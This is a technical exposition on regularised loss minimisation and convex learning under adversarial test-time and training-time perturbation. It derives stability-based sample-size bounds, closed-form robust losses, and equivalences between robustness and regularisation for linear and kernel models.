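# Regularised loss minimisation and convex learning under adversarial perturbation

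## Convex learners and the two points at which data can be perturbed

Supervised machine learning fits a prediction rule to labelled examples and then applies it to new inputs. The simplest such rule, a linear model, has a vector w with one weight for each feature of the input x, and predicts from the weighted sum w·x. Training is the search for the w with the smallest average loss on the examples, where the loss measures how badly w does on one example. If the loss is convex in w (its graph between any two points never rises above the chord joining them), every local minimum is also a global one, and standard optimisation methods can usually find it efficiently. Support vector machines, ridge regression and logistic regression all use linear models with convex losses. Learning theory explains fairly completely how many examples these methods need when nobody has tampered with the data.

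An adversary can perturb data at two points. A spammer may reword a message so that a trained filter lets it through, or may plant misleading messages in the filter's training data. Researchers call tampering with test inputs evasion and tampering with training data poisoning. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, credits this distinction to Biggio and colleagues (2013). To see how either kind of tampering weakens the learning guarantee, one first needs the guarantee for clean data and its proof, because the two kinds affect different steps of the proof.

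### Regularised loss minimisation

Let S = (z₁, …, z_m) be a sample of m examples, independent draws from an unknown distribution D. Write ℓ(w, z) for the loss of w on example z, L_S(w) for the average loss on the sample, and L_D(w) for the expected loss on a fresh draw from D. Regularised loss minimisation (RLM) is the rule

A(S) = the w that minimises L_S(w) + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w and λ > 0 sets the price of large weights.

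Ridge regression is RLM with the squared loss ½(w·x − y)². Its closed-form solution is w = (2λmI + Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σyᵢxᵢ. The penalty contributes the term 2λmI, which keeps the matrix invertible for any inputs. The soft support vector machine, which can handle data that no straight boundary separates, is RLM with the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y w·x} for labels y = ±1. An example has zero loss only if it lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin.

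Users of a classifier usually care about the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. That loss is not convex, and minimising it over linear classifiers is NP-hard when no classifier fits the data perfectly. The hinge loss is used as a surrogate because it is convex and never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so any bound on expected hinge loss also bounds the error rate. The learned classifier's error rate is at most the sum of three terms: the best achievable error rate, the gap between the smallest expected hinge loss and that error rate, and the learner's excess risk (its expected hinge loss minus that of the best parameters allowed). More data shrinks only the excess risk. The gap depends on the distribution, and outliers can make it large because the hinge loss keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side, while the 0-1 loss stays at 1. Capping the hinge loss at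 1 gives the "ramp loss", which limits the influence of any single point but is not convex and is computationally intractable to minimise.

Convexity alone does not make a problem learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show this with a single weight and the squared loss (wx − y)². Suppose every example in the sample is (x, y) = (μ, −1) for some tiny μ. If the distribution D contains only this example, w = −1/μ has zero loss and any w above −1/(2μ) has loss at least 1/4. If D also contains the example (1, 0) with probability μ, any w below −1/(2μ) has expected loss at least 1/(4μ), while w = 0 has expected loss below 1. When μ is small enough compared with 1/m, the sample looks the same in both cases with probability at least 99%, so the learner must be badly wrong in one of them. Restricting w to [−1, 1] does not help if inputs may be as large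 as 1/μ.

In a convex-Lipschitz-bounded problem with parameters ρ and B, the loss of every example is convex in w and ρ-Lipschitz, meaning |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z)| ≤ ρ‖w − v‖, and the learner is compared with parameters of norm at most B. For the hinge loss, ρ is the largest norm of any input. A convex-smooth-bounded problem instead requires the loss to be nonnegative and its gradient to be β-Lipschitz. The squared loss (w·x − y)² is smooth with β = 2‖x‖², but it is Lipschitz only on a bounded region. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) is both Lipschitz and smooth, with ρ = ‖x‖ and β = ‖x‖²/4.

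### The clean-data guarantee

RLM learns every convex-Lipschitz-bounded problem. The proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* relies on algorithmic stability, which here means that replacing one training example barely changes the output.

Write f_S(w) = L_S(w) + λ‖w‖² for the objective. The penalty makes it strongly convex: it rises at least quadratically as w moves away from the minimiser, so that for every v

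f_S(v) − f_S(A(S)) ≥ λ‖v − A(S)‖².

Now swap the i-th example zᵢ for some other example z′, call the new sample S′, and let v = A(S′). The objectives f_S and f_S′ differ in one of their m loss terms, and v does at least as well as A(S) on f_S′. Therefore

f_S(v) − f_S(A(S)) ≤ [ℓ(v, zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]/m + [ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(v, z′)]/m ≤ 2ρ‖v − A(S)‖/m,

where the last inequality is the Lipschitz condition applied twice. Putting the lower and upper bounds together and dividing by the distance gives

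‖A(S′) − A(S)‖ ≤ 2ρ/(λm).

The loss on any one example then changes by at most ρ times this distance, which is 2ρ²/(λm).

To bound overfitting, let z′ also be a fresh draw from D. The vector A(S′) comes from a sample without zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ equals the expected loss of RLM on new data. The vector A(S) comes from a sample with zᵢ, and its expected loss on zᵢ, averaged over i, is the expected training loss. The expected gap between test loss and training loss therefore equals the expected change in loss on zᵢ, which is at most 2ρ²/(λm).

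What remains is the training loss itself. Since A(S) minimises f_S, its training loss is at most L_S(w*) + λ‖w*‖² for any fixed w*, and the expected value of L_S(w*) is L_D(w*). Adding the stability term gives, for every w* of norm at most B,

E[L_D(A(S))] ≤ L_D(w*) + λB² + 2ρ²/(λm).

A larger λ makes the rule more stable but makes it fit the sample less well. Setting λ = √(2ρ²/(B²m)) makes the two extra terms equal, at ρB√(2/m) each, so they sum to ρB√(8/m). Therefore m = 8ρ²B²/α² examples are enough for an expected excess risk of at most α.

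This bound does not depend on the dimension d, which is a large part of its appeal. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of deciding whether a short document is about sport, using a vector that records which dictionary words occur in it. The dictionary, and therefore d, may exceed 100,000 words, but a short document has few distinct words, and weights on a few dozen words should be enough to identify the topic, so ρ²B² is below 10,000. At α = 0.1, the formula still gives a sample size of up to eight million documents, so it is more useful for showing how m scales than for deciding how much data to collect. One pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step after each fresh example, has the same guarantee without the constant 8.

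The guarantee holds on average over samples. By Markov's inequality, running the rule with target αδ gives an excess risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, but this multiplies the sample size by 1/δ². For losses between 0 and 1, one can instead train on about log₂(1/δ) separate chunks of data and pick the result that performs best on a further held-out chunk. The sample size m then grows only slightly faster than log(1/δ).

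The proof for smooth losses is similar, except that an example's influence now depends on its own loss. Replacing zᵢ with z′ moves the minimiser by at most √(8β)/(λm) · (√(ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)) + √(ℓ(A(S′), z′))). This bound is enough on clean data with ℓ(0, z) ≤ 1, where m ≥ 150βB²/α² examples and λ = α/(3B²) give expected excess risk at most α. Under the Lipschitz condition, no single example can move the minimiser by more than 2ρ/(λm), but in ridge regression there is no such limit on the effect of a planted example with a huge label.

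In the Lipschitz proof, the bound on how far the minimiser moves holds for any zᵢ and z′ that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, including ones an adversary has picked. Only two later steps need the examples to come from D. One equates the loss on a left-out example with the loss on new data, and the other replaces L_S(w*) by L_D(w*). Both steps fail if an adversary rewrites part of the sample. They still hold if the adversary moves test inputs instead, but L_D is then no longer the quantity that matters.

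### Why the proof goes through stability

A more familiar way to get such guarantees is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that with enough data, training loss is close to expected loss for all allowed w at once. Whatever minimises the training loss then nearly minimises the expected loss. This works for linear prediction. *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, states a uniform bound for convex Lipschitz losses of w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of features. The bound depends on the norms and on m in the same way as above, and does not depend on dimension. Both approaches work for support vector machines, and minimising training loss over a norm ball without regularisation would work as well.

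For general convex losses, uniform convergence can fail. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample in which the learner must find the centre of a cloud of points with some coordinates missing. Each example is a point x with a 0–1 vector a marking its visible coordinates, and the loss is the distance between x and the proposed centre w, measured only on those coordinates. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. Let x always be the origin, let each coordinate be visible independently with probability ½, and let the dimension be 2^m, where m is the number of training examples. With probability above 0.63, at least one coordinate is invisible in all m examples. The unit vector along that coordinate then minimises the training loss, at 0, but has expected loss ½, while the origin has expected loss 0.

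In infinitely many dimensions such a coordinate exists almost surely, however large the sample. Adding a small strictly convex term makes the minimiser unique, but its expected loss is still at least ½ when the optimum is at most 0.01, so ties between minimisers do not explain the failure. RLM solves the same problem at the usual rate by the stability proof above, which involves only the values of w that the rule outputs and the fixed competitor w*.

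A limit ‖w‖ ≤ s cannot replace the penalty λ‖w‖² in this problem, although textbooks often present the penalty as a convenient stand-in for such a limit. No s chosen in advance works for all distributions, because s must shrink to 0 when x is always the origin and go to 1 when x is always a particular unit vector. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that, in a very general setting, a problem is learnable exactly when some stable rule approximately minimises the training loss. Stability is therefore the broader of the two tools, and the one that already describes what happens when somebody replaces an example.

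### Perturbing the test input

In a test-time attack the training data are clean. The adversary knows the learned model, receives a test input x, and may move it to any x̃ within distance r of x in a stated norm. The choice of norm matters. A limit of r in the maximum norm allows every feature to change by r at the same time, whereas a limit of r in Euclidean norm restricts the total change. The robust loss of w on an example is the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can produce, and adversarial training minimises the average robust loss on the training set, with or without a penalty. (For linear models the inner maximum has a simple closed form.)

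Two incompatible conventions define a successful attack on a classifier h. Let c(x) be the true label of x. The corrupted-input risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation x̃ of x has h(x̃) ≠ c(x), so the adversary wins if the prediction differs from the original input's label. The error-region risk is the probability that some allowed x̃ has h(x̃) ≠ c(x̃), so the adversary must reach a point that h misclassifies. Gourdeau calls these constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball robustness, respectively.

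The corrupted-input risk and the error-region risk can differ by ½ in either direction, as a small example shows. Inputs are real numbers, with true label + from 0 upwards and − below 0. Half of the data sit at 0.1 and half at −1, and r = 0.2. If the classifier is the true rule, an adversary can push 0.1 to −0.05, where the prediction becomes −. The corrupted-input risk is therefore ½, but the error-region risk is 0 because the classifier is correct at every point. If the classifier's boundary is instead at −0.2, no allowed perturbation changes any prediction, so the corrupted-input risk is 0. But the adversary can still push 0.1 to −0.05, where the prediction is now wrong, so the error-region risk is ½.

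The two risks agree when no allowed perturbation changes the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, regard this as the normal case for images and speech under small enough perturbations. Gourdeau is a little more careful, noting that classes such as boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are well separated, but that a few strokes can turn some handwritten MNIST digits into others. The two risks diverge as r grows. Once the adversary can reach every input, a constant classifier minimises the corrupted-input risk, whereas only the target function itself has error-region risk 0.

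Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region risk, partly because the true rule is then always perfectly robust and accuracy never conflicts with robustness. Gourdeau thinks the choice should depend on the problem. The corrupted-input risk suits convex learners better because the robust hinge loss compares the prediction at x̃ with the label y that came with x, and so bounds that risk from above. Computing the error-region risk requires the true label at x̃, which the training set does not contain and which may not exist in regression with noisy responses. Results that seem to conflict may use different risks. The guarantees with modest sample sizes that Diochnos and colleagues survey all use the corrupted-input risk, while their own lower bound, which is exponential in the dimension, uses the error-region risk.

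### Corrupting the training sample

In a training-time attack, the learner receives a corrupted sample, but the test data are clean. Three versions are common, each with a corruption level η between 0 and 1.

- Label flips: the adversary may change the labels of up to ηm examples and must leave the inputs alone.
- Huber contamination: the learner's examples are independent draws from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηQ, where the adversary picks the distribution Q before anyone draws the sample. The good examples are still a random sample from D.
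- Replacement: the adversary inspects the whole sample, picks up to ηm examples, and puts anything at all in their place.

Replacement is the strongest of these models. An adversary that can replace examples can also flip labels, and can imitate Huber contamination up to random variation in the number of bad examples. It can also remove the examples that would have determined the boundary, after which the remaining examples no longer behave like independent draws from D. Close relatives of these models appear in older learning theory as malicious noise and nasty noise. Diochnos and colleagues consider a weaker adversary that only removes examples, so every label left in the sample is correct.

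A single adversary can attack at both points. Diochnos and colleagues formalise this as a hybrid attack, in which a poisoner alters the sample and then passes information to an evader, who perturbs the test inputs knowing both the learned classifier and what the poisoner did. Backdoor attacks are a special case.

### What the clean theorem leaves open

With 8ρ²B²/α² clean examples, RLM has expected excess risk at most α, for every distribution and in any dimension. Which parts of this guarantee still hold under each adversary, and how much larger must the sample size m be?

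When test inputs are perturbed, the excess risk must be the learner's expected robust loss minus the smallest expected robust loss that any w of norm at most B achieves. One can then ask whether m still grows like 1/α², how it depends on r, and for which norms it again depends on the dimension. A small excess risk is not enough for safety, however. Diochnos and colleagues point out that if the perturbations are so large that even the best classifier has corrupted-input risk close to 1, matching it is trivial, so the best achievable robust loss matters as well as the excess over it.

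When the training sample is corrupted, the learner is still judged by the clean loss L_D, but the form of the guarantee changes. If the adversary controls a fixed fraction η of the data, collecting more data also gives the adversary more examples to corrupt, so one should expect a bound of the form α + g(η), where m controls α but does not affect g. This leaves three separate questions: how small g can be, whether RLM attains that value with the λ that suits clean data, and whether another learner does better at a similar sample size. The answers may differ between label flips, Huber contamination and replacement. Under a hybrid attack, it is unknown whether a given r and a given η together do about as much harm as the sum of their separate harms, or much more.

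## What a worst-case test perturbation does to a convex loss

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) point out in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* that finding the most damaging allowed perturbation is NP-hard for a deep neural network. For a linear model it takes a line of algebra, and the result shows how training against this perturbation differs from ordinary training.

### The robust loss in closed form

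Take a classifier w, an example (x, y) with y = ±1, and a loss ℓ(y w·x) that never increases as the margin y w·x grows. The hinge and logistic losses both have this form. Adding δ to the input changes the margin to y w·x + y w·δ, so the adversary needs to make y w·δ as negative as possible. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. With a budget of r and a free choice of sign, the adversary can lower the margin by r‖w‖* and no further. The robust loss is therefore

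ℓ(y w·x − r‖w‖*).

This is max{0, 1 − y w·x + r‖w‖*} for the hinge loss and log(1 + exp(−y w·x + r‖w‖*)) for the logistic loss.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the limit is on the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, and if it is on the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the worst perturbation for any norm. For the Euclidean norm it is −y r w/‖w‖, and for the maximum norm it shifts each feature by r in the direction opposite to the sign of y times its weight. Neither perturbation depends on x, so the same vector is worst for every positive example, and its negative is worst for every negative example.

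In regression the adversary wants a large residual y − w·x − w·δ. Since w·δ can take any value between −r‖w‖* and r‖w‖*, the largest absolute residual is |y − w·x| + r‖w‖*, and the robust squared loss is

(|y − w·x| + r‖w‖*)².

Here the direction of the attack does depend on the example, because the adversary pushes the prediction further from y, on whichever side it already lies. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for any lower-semicontinuous convex function of w·x. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so only the two values w·x ± r‖w‖* need checking.

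### A worked example

Let w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.25) and r = 0.2. The Euclidean norm of w is 5 and its absolute weights sum to 7. If x is a positive example, its clean margin is 3 − 1 = 2. A Euclidean adversary lowers the margin by 0.2 × 5 = 1, and a maximum-norm adversary lowers it by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The last column uses the same x as a regression input with response 2.5.

| Adversary | Worst input | w·x | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
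|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.25) | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Euclidean | (0.88, 0.41) | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.25 |
| Maximum norm | (0.8, 0.45) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 3.61 |

At the same r, the maximum-norm adversary does at least as much damage as the Euclidean adversary, because its set of allowed perturbations contains the Euclidean adversary's set. The difference is small in two dimensions but can grow with the dimension d, since ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d times the Euclidean norm. With 10,000 equal weights, the maximum-norm adversary lowers the margin 100 times as much.

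### Convexity survives, smoothness may not

For any fixed perturbation δ, the loss on (x + δ, y) is a convex function of w. The robust loss is the maximum of these functions over δ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Between any two weight vectors, each function lies on or below its own chord, which lies on or below the chord joining the two maxima, so the maximum also lies on or below that chord. Averaging over examples and adding λ‖w‖² preserve convexity, so adversarial training of a linear model is still a convex problem.

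The closed form gives a second proof that the worst-case loss is convex in w. The reduced margin y w·x − r‖w‖* is concave in w, and a convex, non-increasing function of a concave function is convex. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) uses this proof for logistic regression.

The loss also remains Lipschitz, with a larger constant. For the hinge loss, that constant, ρ, increases from the largest norm of any input to the largest norm of any perturbed input. This adds r under a Euclidean adversary and up to r√d under a maximum-norm one. The next section covers how the increase affects sample size.

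Smoothness is more easily lost, because a norm has a kink at zero. At w = 0, the robust logistic loss on (x, y) has slope ½(r‖u‖* − y u·x) in a direction u and slope ½(r‖u‖* + y u·x) in the opposite direction. If the loss were differentiable there, these slopes would add up to zero, but they add up to r‖u‖*. The robust loss therefore has no gradient at w = 0 for any r > 0, although the clean logistic loss is smooth everywhere.

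A sharp enough kink keeps the minimiser at zero. Averaging the slopes over the sample shows that w = 0 minimises the average robust logistic loss exactly when r is at least the norm of the mean of yᵢxᵢ. At that radius the adversary can cancel the average difference between the classes. Ribeiro and colleagues prove the analogous result for squared loss, where the threshold is ‖Σyᵢxᵢ‖/Σ|yᵢ|.

A maximum-norm adversary creates many more kinks, since ‖w‖₁ has one wherever any weight is zero. The robust squared loss also has a kink wherever the model fits an example exactly, because of the term |y − w·x|. These kinks slow down or destabilise some gradient methods and explain several features of the solutions described below.

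### When robustness is the same as a penalty

The term r‖w‖* is inside the loss, although it resembles a penalty on large weights. Whether it can be moved outside depends on how the adversary's budget is divided among the examples.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary with a single budget c for the whole training set. It may move the inputs by any δ₁, …, δ_m with ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_m‖ ≤ c. The learner minimises the worst total hinge loss with no penalty at all. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, this problem is identical to minimising

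c‖w‖* + Σ max{0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ}.

The proof shows that the two objectives are equal at every w. Moving example i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖*, so the total rises by at most c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound because the data are not separable, so every w misclassifies some example. That example is on the sloping part of the hinge, and using the whole budget on it raises its loss by exactly c‖w‖*. An adversary who must attack a single example can therefore raise the total loss as much as one who may spread the same budget over all of them.

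In the Euclidean case the result is a support vector machine with penalty c‖w‖ instead of λ‖w‖². The two penalties give the same family of solutions, but the value of c that matches a given λ depends on the data. On separable data, the penalised objective may be only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because when every example has margin above 1, the adversary must use part of the perturbation budget before any loss appears.

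Xu and colleagues also use this equivalence to explain why support vector machines generalise. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, pair each test point with a nearby training point of the same label, and show that the fraction of unpaired points goes to zero as the sample grows. This proves consistency without the stability argument of the previous section. However, the pairing divides the input space into small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension, so the argument does not give a dimension-free rate like the one from stability.

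The same authors found a similar equivalence for the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖₁. Let X be the matrix with the training inputs as rows, so that each column holds one feature, and let y be the vector of responses. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), the adversary may add to column j any vector of Euclidean norm at most cⱼ, independently of what it does to the other columns. The worst residual norm is then

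‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

By the triangle inequality, the worst-case loss cannot exceed this value. The adversary reaches it by moving every column along the residual vector, with signs chosen so that the effects add up. When all the cⱼ are equal, minimising the worst-case loss is the square-root lasso, named for its unsquared residual norm. It has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso once the penalty is retuned. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, presents the equivalence as a standard theorem.

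The lasso is robust to disturbed features, but it is not stable when an example is replaced. Xu and colleagues prove in the same paper that no algorithm that encourages sparse solutions can be stable, and the lasso is such an algorithm. The clean guarantee for regularised loss minimisation relied on the squared Euclidean penalty, so a penalty derived from a robustness problem may not support the same proof.

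Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, generalise these regression results. Let g be the norm that measures the residual vector and h any norm on the weights. If the adversary may add to X any matrix Δ with g(Δv) ≤ λh(v) for every vector v, the largest residual norm is exactly g(y − Xw) + λh(w). They also show that robustness and regularisation are not equivalent for general perturbation sets.

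In their proof, the worst Δ moves each example by an amount proportional to its residual, so badly fitted examples receive most of the budget. The lasso adversary does the same, and the support vector machine adversary can put its entire budget on one misclassified point. All three adversaries have a single budget for the whole training set and use it where it increases the loss most. An adversary at test time may move every input by up to r, but it cannot transfer what it doesn't use on one input to another.

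### Why a limit per example is not an ordinary penalty

For the hinge loss, a worst-case perturbation of size up to r raises the loss on an example by exactly r‖w‖* if the clean margin is at most 1, and does not raise it if the margin is above 1 + r‖w‖*. The adversarial training objective therefore equals the average loss plus a penalty of r‖w‖* only at those w for which every example has margin at most 1. At any other w, the penalty is larger than the increase in average loss that the adversary can cause.

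Xu and colleagues consider per-example limits overly conservative, because the smallest per-example set that contains all their perturbations lets every example move by c, for a total of mc. The objection is fair if the perturbations represent noise, which seldom pushes every point in its worst direction at once. It is weaker when they come from a spammer, who can reword every message.

Huang and colleagues study the term that a per-example adversary adds to the logistic loss,

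R(w) = ℓ(y w·x − r‖w‖*) − ℓ(y w·x).

This added term depends on the data and need not be convex, even though the whole robust loss is. Their counterexample has one feature, with x = 1, y = 1 and r = 0.5. For w ≥ 0 the added term is log(1 + exp(−0.5w)) − log(1 + exp(−w)). It is 0 at w = 0, rises to about 0.19 near w = 1.8, and falls to 0.007 by w = 10, whereas a norm penalty would keep growing. The added term shrinks because a larger weight also raises the clean margin, and the perturbation barely affects the loss of an example that the model classifies very confidently.

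On separable data, ordinary logistic regression without a penalty has no minimiser, because scaling up a separating w drives the loss towards zero. Huang and colleagues show that adversarial training has a finite solution if the gap between the two classes is less than 2r, since the perturbed classes are then no longer separable. If the gap is wider, some w satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ > r‖w‖* for every example, and scaling it up drives the robust loss towards zero as well. Huang and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a weaker form of regularisation.

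The robust loss is not always strongly convex by itself, so a learner who needs a unique, stable solution on every sample must keep the regularisation term λ‖w‖².

### Linear regression between interpolation and zero

Ribeiro and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does in linear regression as r grows. Expanding the robust squared loss and averaging over the sample gives

mean(eᵢ²) + 2r‖w‖* mean|eᵢ| + r²‖w‖*²,

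where eᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the clean residual. The middle term distinguishes this from ridge regression and the lasso. It multiplies the size of the weights by the average absolute residual, so shrinkage is weak when the model fits well and strong when it fits badly.

Suppose there are more features than examples (d > m) and X has rank m. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest ‖w‖* is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that it minimises the average robust loss if and only if 0 < r ≤ r̄, where

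r̄ = 1/(m · maxᵢ|αᵢ|)

and α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. At an interpolating solution every residual is zero, so every |eᵢ| is at its kink. Any small change of w that shrinks the norm must raise some |eᵢ| at a constant rate, and below r̄ this costs more than the smaller norm saves.

The jump occurs even with a single training example. Let y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1 in Euclidean norm, and write w = ax. Adversarial training with perturbation radius r minimises the square of |1 − a| + r|a|. Between a = 0 and a = 1 this sum has slope r − 1. For r < 1 the minimum is therefore at a = 1, which fits the example exactly, and for r > 1 it is at a = 0. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so it does not fit the example exactly for any λ > 0. It approaches the minimum-norm interpolator only as λ → 0, whereas adversarial training returns that interpolator whenever 0 < r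 < 1.

Simulations with 60 training points and 200 Gaussian features agree with the theorem. As r fell, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at r̄, while the errors of ridge and the lasso declined gradually.

When the responses contain noise, adversarial training with a radius below r̄ therefore fits that noise exactly and only affects which interpolating solution is chosen. This choice still has some value, because the square root of the expected robust squared loss exceeds the square root of the clean one by at most r‖w‖*, and the chosen interpolator has the smallest ‖w‖* of all exact fits. However, the training and test norms have to match. If w has a small Euclidean norm but the attack is in the maximum norm, the bound involves ‖w‖₁ and can be √d times larger.

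Between r̄ and the radius at which the solution becomes zero, adversarial training resembles ridge regression (for Euclidean perturbations) or the lasso (for maximum-norm ones). Ribeiro and colleagues prove an exact match under restrictive conditions: all responses are positive, every feature has mean zero, and the solution satisfies ‖w‖*‖xᵢ‖ ≤ yᵢ for every example. No prediction can then exceed its response, so |eᵢ| = eᵢ, and because the features have mean zero, the average residual equals the average response ȳ. The middle term becomes 2rȳ‖w‖*, a true penalty whose strength depends on ȳ. In a model with no intercept, adding a positive constant to every response would therefore increase the shrinkage, whereas it would leave the lasso's solution unchanged because the features have mean zero.

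Outside these conditions the match is only approximate, but it can be close. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables, the coefficients from maximum-norm adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso across the range of penalties. The adversarial objective is closer in form to that of the square-root lasso, which is the root-mean-square residual plus r‖w‖₁. By the triangle inequality, this sum is an upper bound on the square root of the average robust squared loss, with equality when all residuals have the same absolute value.

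Both methods also let the user set the parameter without knowing the noise level. The error bounds for the ordinary lasso require a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which the user rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar bound for maximum-norm adversarial training with any radius r above 3‖Xᵀε‖_∞/‖ε‖₁, where ε is the vector of noise terms and ‖·‖_∞ is the maximum norm. Doubling the noise doubles the numerator and denominator, so the threshold stays the same. For Gaussian noise and features bounded by M, a radius of order M√((log d)/m) is enough. For large m this radius is above r̄, so the guarantee does not apply to the solutions that fit the noise exactly.

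In experiments on predicting a wheat trait from genetic data, they set the radius r by putting simulated noise into the formula and got results comparable to those of a lasso tuned by cross-validation. This radius is chosen for clean prediction and need not equal the radius of any real attack. Even when they tested under attack, the best training radius was not always the test radius.

### A softened adversary

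Wang and colleagues replace the single worst input with a probability distribution over the allowed inputs. The adversary chooses the distribution, but pays a price for departing from the uniform one. With τ as the price per unit of relative entropy (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the robust loss becomes

τ log E[exp(ℓ(w, (x + δ, y))/τ)],

where δ is uniform on the ball of radius r. As τ goes to 0 this tends to the worst-case loss, and as τ grows it tends to the average loss under random noise. It is convex in w whenever the clean loss is. For logistic regression it is also differentiable at w = 0, so it repairs the kink described above. In exchange it is never larger than the true robust loss, and a small value gives less assurance against a real adversary.

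Wang and colleagues show that, when r and τ are small and the loss is smooth in the input (which excludes the hinge), their method approximately adds a penalty to the clean loss. The form of the penalty depends on r/τ. When this ratio is large, the penalty is r times the average dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. In logistic regression, this equals r‖w‖* times the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, which explains why the term in Huang and colleagues' example shrinks as confidence grows.

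If r/τ is small, the penalty is proportional to the variance of the change in loss under a random perturbation. For Euclidean perturbations of a linear classifier, this variance is proportional to r²‖w‖²/(d + 2). The penalty is then quadratic in ‖w‖, as in ridge regression, but it becomes very weak in high dimension because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to w and barely changes the margin. A user who sets τ too high is in effect training against random noise. For intermediate values of r/τ, the penalty interpolates between this form and the one for large r/τ.

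### Kernels

A kernel method applies a linear model to a feature vector Φ(x), which may have infinitely many coordinates. It works only with the inner products k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). Ribeiro and colleagues note that their closed form also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces. An adversary who could move Φ(x) itself by a distance s would lower the margin by s‖w‖, as before.

A real adversary moves x, and the kernel determines how much Φ(x) changes as a result. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on support vector machines, bound that change using k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), the squared distance between the two feature vectors. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2b²)) with width b, moving x by a Euclidean distance r moves Φ(x) by at most r/b. The robust loss is therefore at most ℓ(y w·Φ(x) − (r/b)‖w‖), which is convex in w and easy to compute. The bound can be loose, since every Φ(x)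 has length 1 and most points within r/b of it are not the feature vector of any input. The bound gets worse as b decreases.

The equivalence between a pooled budget and a norm penalty also holds for kernel support vector machines, with the perturbations measured in feature space. It still requires that no linear classifier in that space can separate the training data. With a Gaussian kernel the training points are always separable, so the penalised objective is again only an upper bound on the worst case.

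## Sample-size guarantees when test data are perturbed

The sample-size guarantee for regularised loss minimisation (RLM) on unperturbed data requires a loss that is convex and Lipschitz in w. For a linear model with the hinge or logistic loss, the robust loss has both properties, so the guarantee extends to adversarial training with almost no extra work.

### The clean theorem applied to the robust loss

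Suppose that ℓ(w, (x̃, y)) is convex and ρ-Lipschitz in w at every input x̃ that the adversary can reach from x. Write ℓ_rob(w, z) for the robust loss on z = (x, y), the largest of these values. Take two weight vectors w and v, and let x̃ be the worst reachable input for w. Then

ℓ_rob(w, z) = ℓ(w, (x̃, y)) ≤ ℓ(v, (x̃, y)) + ρ‖w − v‖ ≤ ℓ_rob(v, z) + ρ‖w − v‖.

The last step holds because the loss of v at x̃ is no greater than its loss at the worst input for v. Swapping w and v gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the robust loss is ρ-Lipschitz with the same ρ. It is also convex, as the previous section showed.

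The training examples are still clean, independent draws from D, so every step of the stability proof goes through with ℓ_rob in place of ℓ. Adversarial training with the penalty λ‖w‖² therefore has expected robust excess risk at most α once

m ≥ 8ρ²B²/α².

At this sample size, the right penalty is λ = α/(2B²), which does not depend on ρ. If B and the target α are fixed, a learner facing a stronger adversary should therefore collect more data but keep λ the same.

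For a linear predictor whose loss is 1-Lipschitz in the margin, ρ is the largest Euclidean norm of any reachable input. If clean inputs have norm at most R, then ρ is R + r under Euclidean perturbations of radius r, and R + r√d under maximum-norm perturbations of the same radius. The table uses R = 1, B = 10 and α = 0.1, which give λ = 0.0005 in every row.

| Adversary | ρ | Sufficient m |
|---|---|---|
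| None | 1 | 80,000 |
| Euclidean, r = 0.1 | 1.1 | 96,800 |
| Maximum norm, r = 0.1, d = 100 | 2 | 320,000 |
| Maximum norm, r = 0.1, d = 10,000 | 11 | 9,680,000 |

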